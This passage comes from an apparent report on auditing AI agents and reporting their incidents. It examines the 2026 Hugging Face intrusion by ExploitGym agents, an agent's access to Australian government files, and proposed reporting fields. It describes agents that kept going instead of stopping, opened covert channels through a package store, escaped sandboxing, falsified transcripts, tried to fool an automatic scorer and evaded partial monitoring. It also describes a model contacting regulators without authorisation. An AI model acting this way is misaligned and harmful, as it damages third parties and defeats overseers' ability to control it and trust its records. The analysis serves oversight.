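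In 13 of the reports, the agent continued instead of stopping or asking a person. Another five give no information about stopping. Of the remaining four, one describes Google's Gemini, which stopped in all three of its intrusions once it recognised that the target was real. In another, an Anthropic research model stopped only after it had broken into a system. In the third, the agent tried to stop but its abort command failed. In the fourth, a Claude model contacted regulators and the media on its own initiative, without its operator's authorisation.

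Six incidents involved tasks that Bouke classes as impossible within the authorised scope, and nine reports do not show whether the task was possible. An impossible task needs a different fix from a possible one that the agent did improperly, but the two are hard to tell apart from published accounts. A second reader agreed with Bouke about feasibility for only 55 per cent of the incidents, mostly because one of them inferred an answer where the other recorded "unknown".

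Bouke proposes that every incident report include:

- whether the agent could have completed the task within its authorised scope
- whether it had a way to stop or refer the task to a person, and whether it tried to use it
- what let the action through, such as an open internet connection, an exposed password or excessive permissions
- how many agents took part, and any channel they used to share information
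- the dates of the event, its detection and its disclosure

An auditor could use these fields to compare incidents at different companies, but not to learn how often the control works, because this short list doesn't include blocked attempts. Bouke asks for those in evaluations and in a more detailed record of each step. An auditor who receives an incident report should therefore also ask for the gate's log of refusals over the same period.

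### The Hugging Face intrusion

The incident with the most published evidence is the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which agents have to exploit a specified software weakness. The agents were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with one another. However, they could install software packages from an internal store called Artifactory, and they used it first as a message board and then to reach the internet.

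OpenAI's technical report describes several points at which a control worked only in part.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What it shows about the controls |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitor flagged unusual network scanning. Responders traced it to the test, but on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop the run. | Detection without intervention |
| 5–6 July | After an outage, OpenAI took the compromised store offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses it had found. | Recovery, with a repair limited to known routes |
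| 7–8 July | OpenAI resumed the tests. Within a day, agents had a new message board and access to the internet. | The repair did not hold |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems. | Blocking failed |
| 19–20 July | An alert led OpenAI to connect its agents with the intrusion, which Hugging Face had disclosed on 16 July. | Detection came after the harm |

A company could cite the 27 June alert as proof that its monitoring worked. An auditor interested in the outcome would also need to know who received the alert, what they were allowed to stop and why they let the run continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on.

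#### What the outsiders could see

OpenAI (2026) disclosed its agents' role on 21 July and later added dated updates to the same page. It published its technical report on 26 August. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published a joint investigation the same day. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the lengths as 37 pages for OpenAI's report and 91 for the outside investigation.

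Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in their joint report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack. OpenAI gave the investigators free use of roughly $400,000 worth of its models.

The investigators had substantial access, but less than METR considers necessary for a thorough investigation. The table compares their access with METR's requirements, as listed in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

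| Needed for a thorough investigation | Available in this one |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal model behind about 95 per cent of the agents |
| Complete transcripts or environments | About 1,300 transcripts, many with small gaps, and no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None; the origin of the behaviour in training was out of scope |

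OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, mainly about which models took part, what they did and why. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, OpenAI's planned repairs and the quality of its own investigation. The formal period began on 26 June, but almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The report therefore provides good evidence of how the agents behaved but very little evidence about whether OpenAI's controls now work.

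OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although the investigators were free to describe the general scope and terms of their work. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted in the report.

To check how complete their evidence was, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that they had a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. They were less sure that the transcripts were accurate. In about 7 per cent of them, agents had falsified part of the record by making it appear that they had run a different command. The falsifications the investigators found were small and obvious, but more skilful ones would have been harder to find. AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, did much of the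 analysis.

The two reports seem to conflict. OpenAI states that none of the manipulation it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use, but Wijk and colleagues found altered results in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors use a different record from those transcripts. An auditor would need to see that record to check this, and the investigators had no mandate to confirm the claims in OpenAI's report.

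The two accounts also differ on why the agents attacked. OpenAI describes agents looking for solutions to their tasks, while Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. If the second account is right, removing the solutions from the internet would not have removed the main reason for the attack.

#### Unsolved tasks and the ratio of 47

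OpenAI reports that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Bouke uses these figures to compare how often agents discussed previously solved and unsolved tasks.

Let D be the number of tasks discussed. Then 0.93D of them came from the 198 unsolved tasks, and 0.07D came from the other 700. The ratio of the two shares is

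(0.93D/198) / (0.07D/700) = 0.004697/0.0001 ≈ 47.

The calculation doesn't require D, the number of tasks agents discussed, which OpenAI did not publish, because D cancels out. For example, 100 discussed tasks would have included 93 of the 198 unsolved tasks (47 per cent) and seven of the 700 solved ones (1 per cent), a ratio of about 47 to 1. Because 93 per cent is a rounded figure, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 44 to 51. The calculation also assumes that both percentages refer to the same 898 tasks.

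The ratio counts tasks, not agents or attempts, and discussing a task on the board is not the same as joining the attack. It therefore doesn't show that an agent with an unsolved task was 47 times as likely to attack Hugging Face. Some unsolved tasks may be solvable but very hard. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the board when they could reason for longer, so part of the difference may come from the time agents spent on hard tasks. Even so, a difference this large supports testing the invoice agent with unpayable invoices.

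An agent may behave the same way if it wrongly believes its task is impossible. In July 2026, agents that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was using in cybersecurity tests acted against real people and organisations. Bouke quotes AISI's explanation that a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe "(incorrectly)" that no solution existed. Bouke still counts this among the six impossible tasks, which seems wrong if a solution did exist. Incident reports would be better if they recorded separately whether the task was possible and whether the agent thought it was.

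The AISI runs also resembled OpenAI's in that several agents shared information through an unintended channel, the test environment had an open route to the internet, and the agents did not stop. AISI published its account in August, the month after the event. None of the reporting duties above would have required it to, since it was testing the models, not developing or supplying them.

### Eighty-four days in Australia

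On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine obtained non-public files from an Australian government website. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* gives dates that show how long the government took to find out.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the event |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent accesses the files | 0 |
| 11 August | OpenAI discovers this while reviewing its models' behaviour | 54 |
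| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the website | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia informs the Australian Signals Directorate | 89 |
| 24 September | The government's announcement makes the incident public | 98 |

Detection took 54 of the 84 days, and OpenAI then waited 30 days before it told anyone affected. If the state deadlines had covered this incident, OpenAI would have had to report by 14 August under New York's 72-hour rule and by 26 August under California's. A deadline that starts at discovery would not have shortened the 54 days that detection took.

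Press accounts describe the site as a health portal, a statistics portal or a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. TechRadar identifies it as the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which publishes figures on medical spending and is separate from patients' records. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The number of sites involved also grew. TechRadar mentions three other agencies that might have been affected. By the parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI had confirmed access to data on at least five government websites, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

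It is less clear whether the agent broke through a control at all. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said it had found a way around blocks that had repeatedly stopped its requests. However, *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) reports that archived code from the site directed visitors to an address that required no login. If so, the site may have had no working block for the agent to defeat. The lack of a login would be a weaker explanation for TechRadar's report that the agent also wrote files to an internal server.

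Neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's logs when Martin wrote. Without them, an outsider can't tell whether a block failed, no block existed, or both happened at different stages. The incident does show that the government's systems failed to detect the access. At the hearing, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the incident might never have been discovered without the company's email.

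### How an auditor can use a report

Incident reports help auditors choose tests because they describe failures the company might not have thought of. For example, OpenAI's agents sent messages by creating folders with long names in a store meant for software. The invoice company's auditor could run two copies of the agent in an isolated system, give both an unpayable invoice and search the supplier register's comment fields for messages between the copies. A test based only on the company's list of communication tools would miss such messages.

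A report can also help an auditor check earlier claims. Suppose the invoice company received a clean opinion for January to June, and a supplier discovers in October that the agent diverted a payment in May. The auditor should find out whether the earlier test left out that kind of payment, used incomplete records or missed the payment by chance. The people who relied on the opinion need to know if it was wrong.

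Reports often also contain new claims. OpenAI says the instructions and software it uses in its products can reduce its agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. It also says its automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs OpenAI tested. Both results come from OpenAI's own experiments after the incident. An auditor could ask how OpenAI chose the runs, repeat the experiment on other runs and measure how often the reviewer flags harmless actions. A flag would also have to lead to a block or a prompt response, and the alert of 27 June led to neither.

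Repeating the original attack is not enough to test a repair. OpenAI blocked the weaknesses it knew of on 5 and 6 July, and a test of only those weaknesses might have passed, but the agents soon found another. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found signing-key material that earlier agents had left in the store and used it to give themselves administrator access again. An auditor checking a repair should try the original route, try variations on it, and search for passwords, accounts and programs that the agent left behind.

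If the invoice company responds to a diverted payment by deleting the agent's second login, the auditor should confirm that the login no longer works, and also repeat the full revocation test and the test of what the agent tries after a block.

### Under-reporting

The number of reported incidents depends heavily on how hard a company looks for them. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI began reviewing around 50 petabytes of data for similar behaviour. According to Information Age, it has informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that the review goes back to tests from November 2025, so some of these incidents may have gone unnoticed for months. At the same inquiry, Anthropic said it had found no cases involving Australian government websites. This could mean that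 its agents behaved better, that its controls blocked them or that its search was less thorough.

Companies also have reasons not to report what they find. A report can bring lawsuits, lost customers and a government inquiry, while a rival that doesn't look for problems has none to disclose. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI had delayed because it wanted to understand the facts first, and acknowledged that sharing partial information would have been better. Article 73 of the AI Act lets a provider send an incomplete first report and finish it later.

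The Australian government is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome. But a legal duty doesn't guarantee prompt reports. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* describes an audit of how Services Australia reported data breaches to the privacy regulator. Of 165 notices over seven years, the agency sent 117 (71 per cent) at least 50 days after it learned of the breach.

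US aviation takes another approach, a confidential reporting system that NASA has run since 1976 for pilots, air traffic controllers and others. NASA removes identifying details before it shares a report. The aviation regulator generally doesn't penalise unintentional violations reported within ten days, although this protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. Because NASA is not the regulator, people can describe a near miss without giving evidence against themselves to the body that licenses them. Bouke notes that a United Nations scientific panel on AI has called for incident reporting like that in aviation and medicine.

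A similar system for agents could collect the blocked attempts and minor failures that fall below the legal thresholds. An engineer could report that an agent had tried to reach the bank through an unused login, even though the gate stopped the attempt. Other companies could then test for the same behaviour before it did harm.

The main objection is that confidentiality can protect a company from the people it has harmed. A supplier whose money went to a thief needs to know immediately, and an anonymous entry in a database wouldn't help. Investigators may also become too considerate of developers. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't want to discourage developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

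It seems best to keep the duties separate. The company should tell affected people promptly and by name, report serious incidents to an authority, and send near misses to a confidential system. California law already combines some of these elements by exempting incident reports from public records requests and requiring the state to publish anonymised summaries each year from 2027. Aviation also has accident investigators who can legally demand evidence, so confidential reports don't have to replace investigations.

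Even a good confidential reporting system wouldn't supply the missing number of attempts. NASA warns that its reports can't be used to estimate how common a problem is, because people choose whether to send them. An auditor can make a better estimate within a single company by comparing its incident register with records that somebody else created. If the invoice company's bank statements show that suppliers refunded 12 duplicate payments in six months, but the register lists only seven, the register omits at least five incidents. The auditor can then find out whether staff didn't recognise them as incidents, didn't know where to report them or had been told not to report them.
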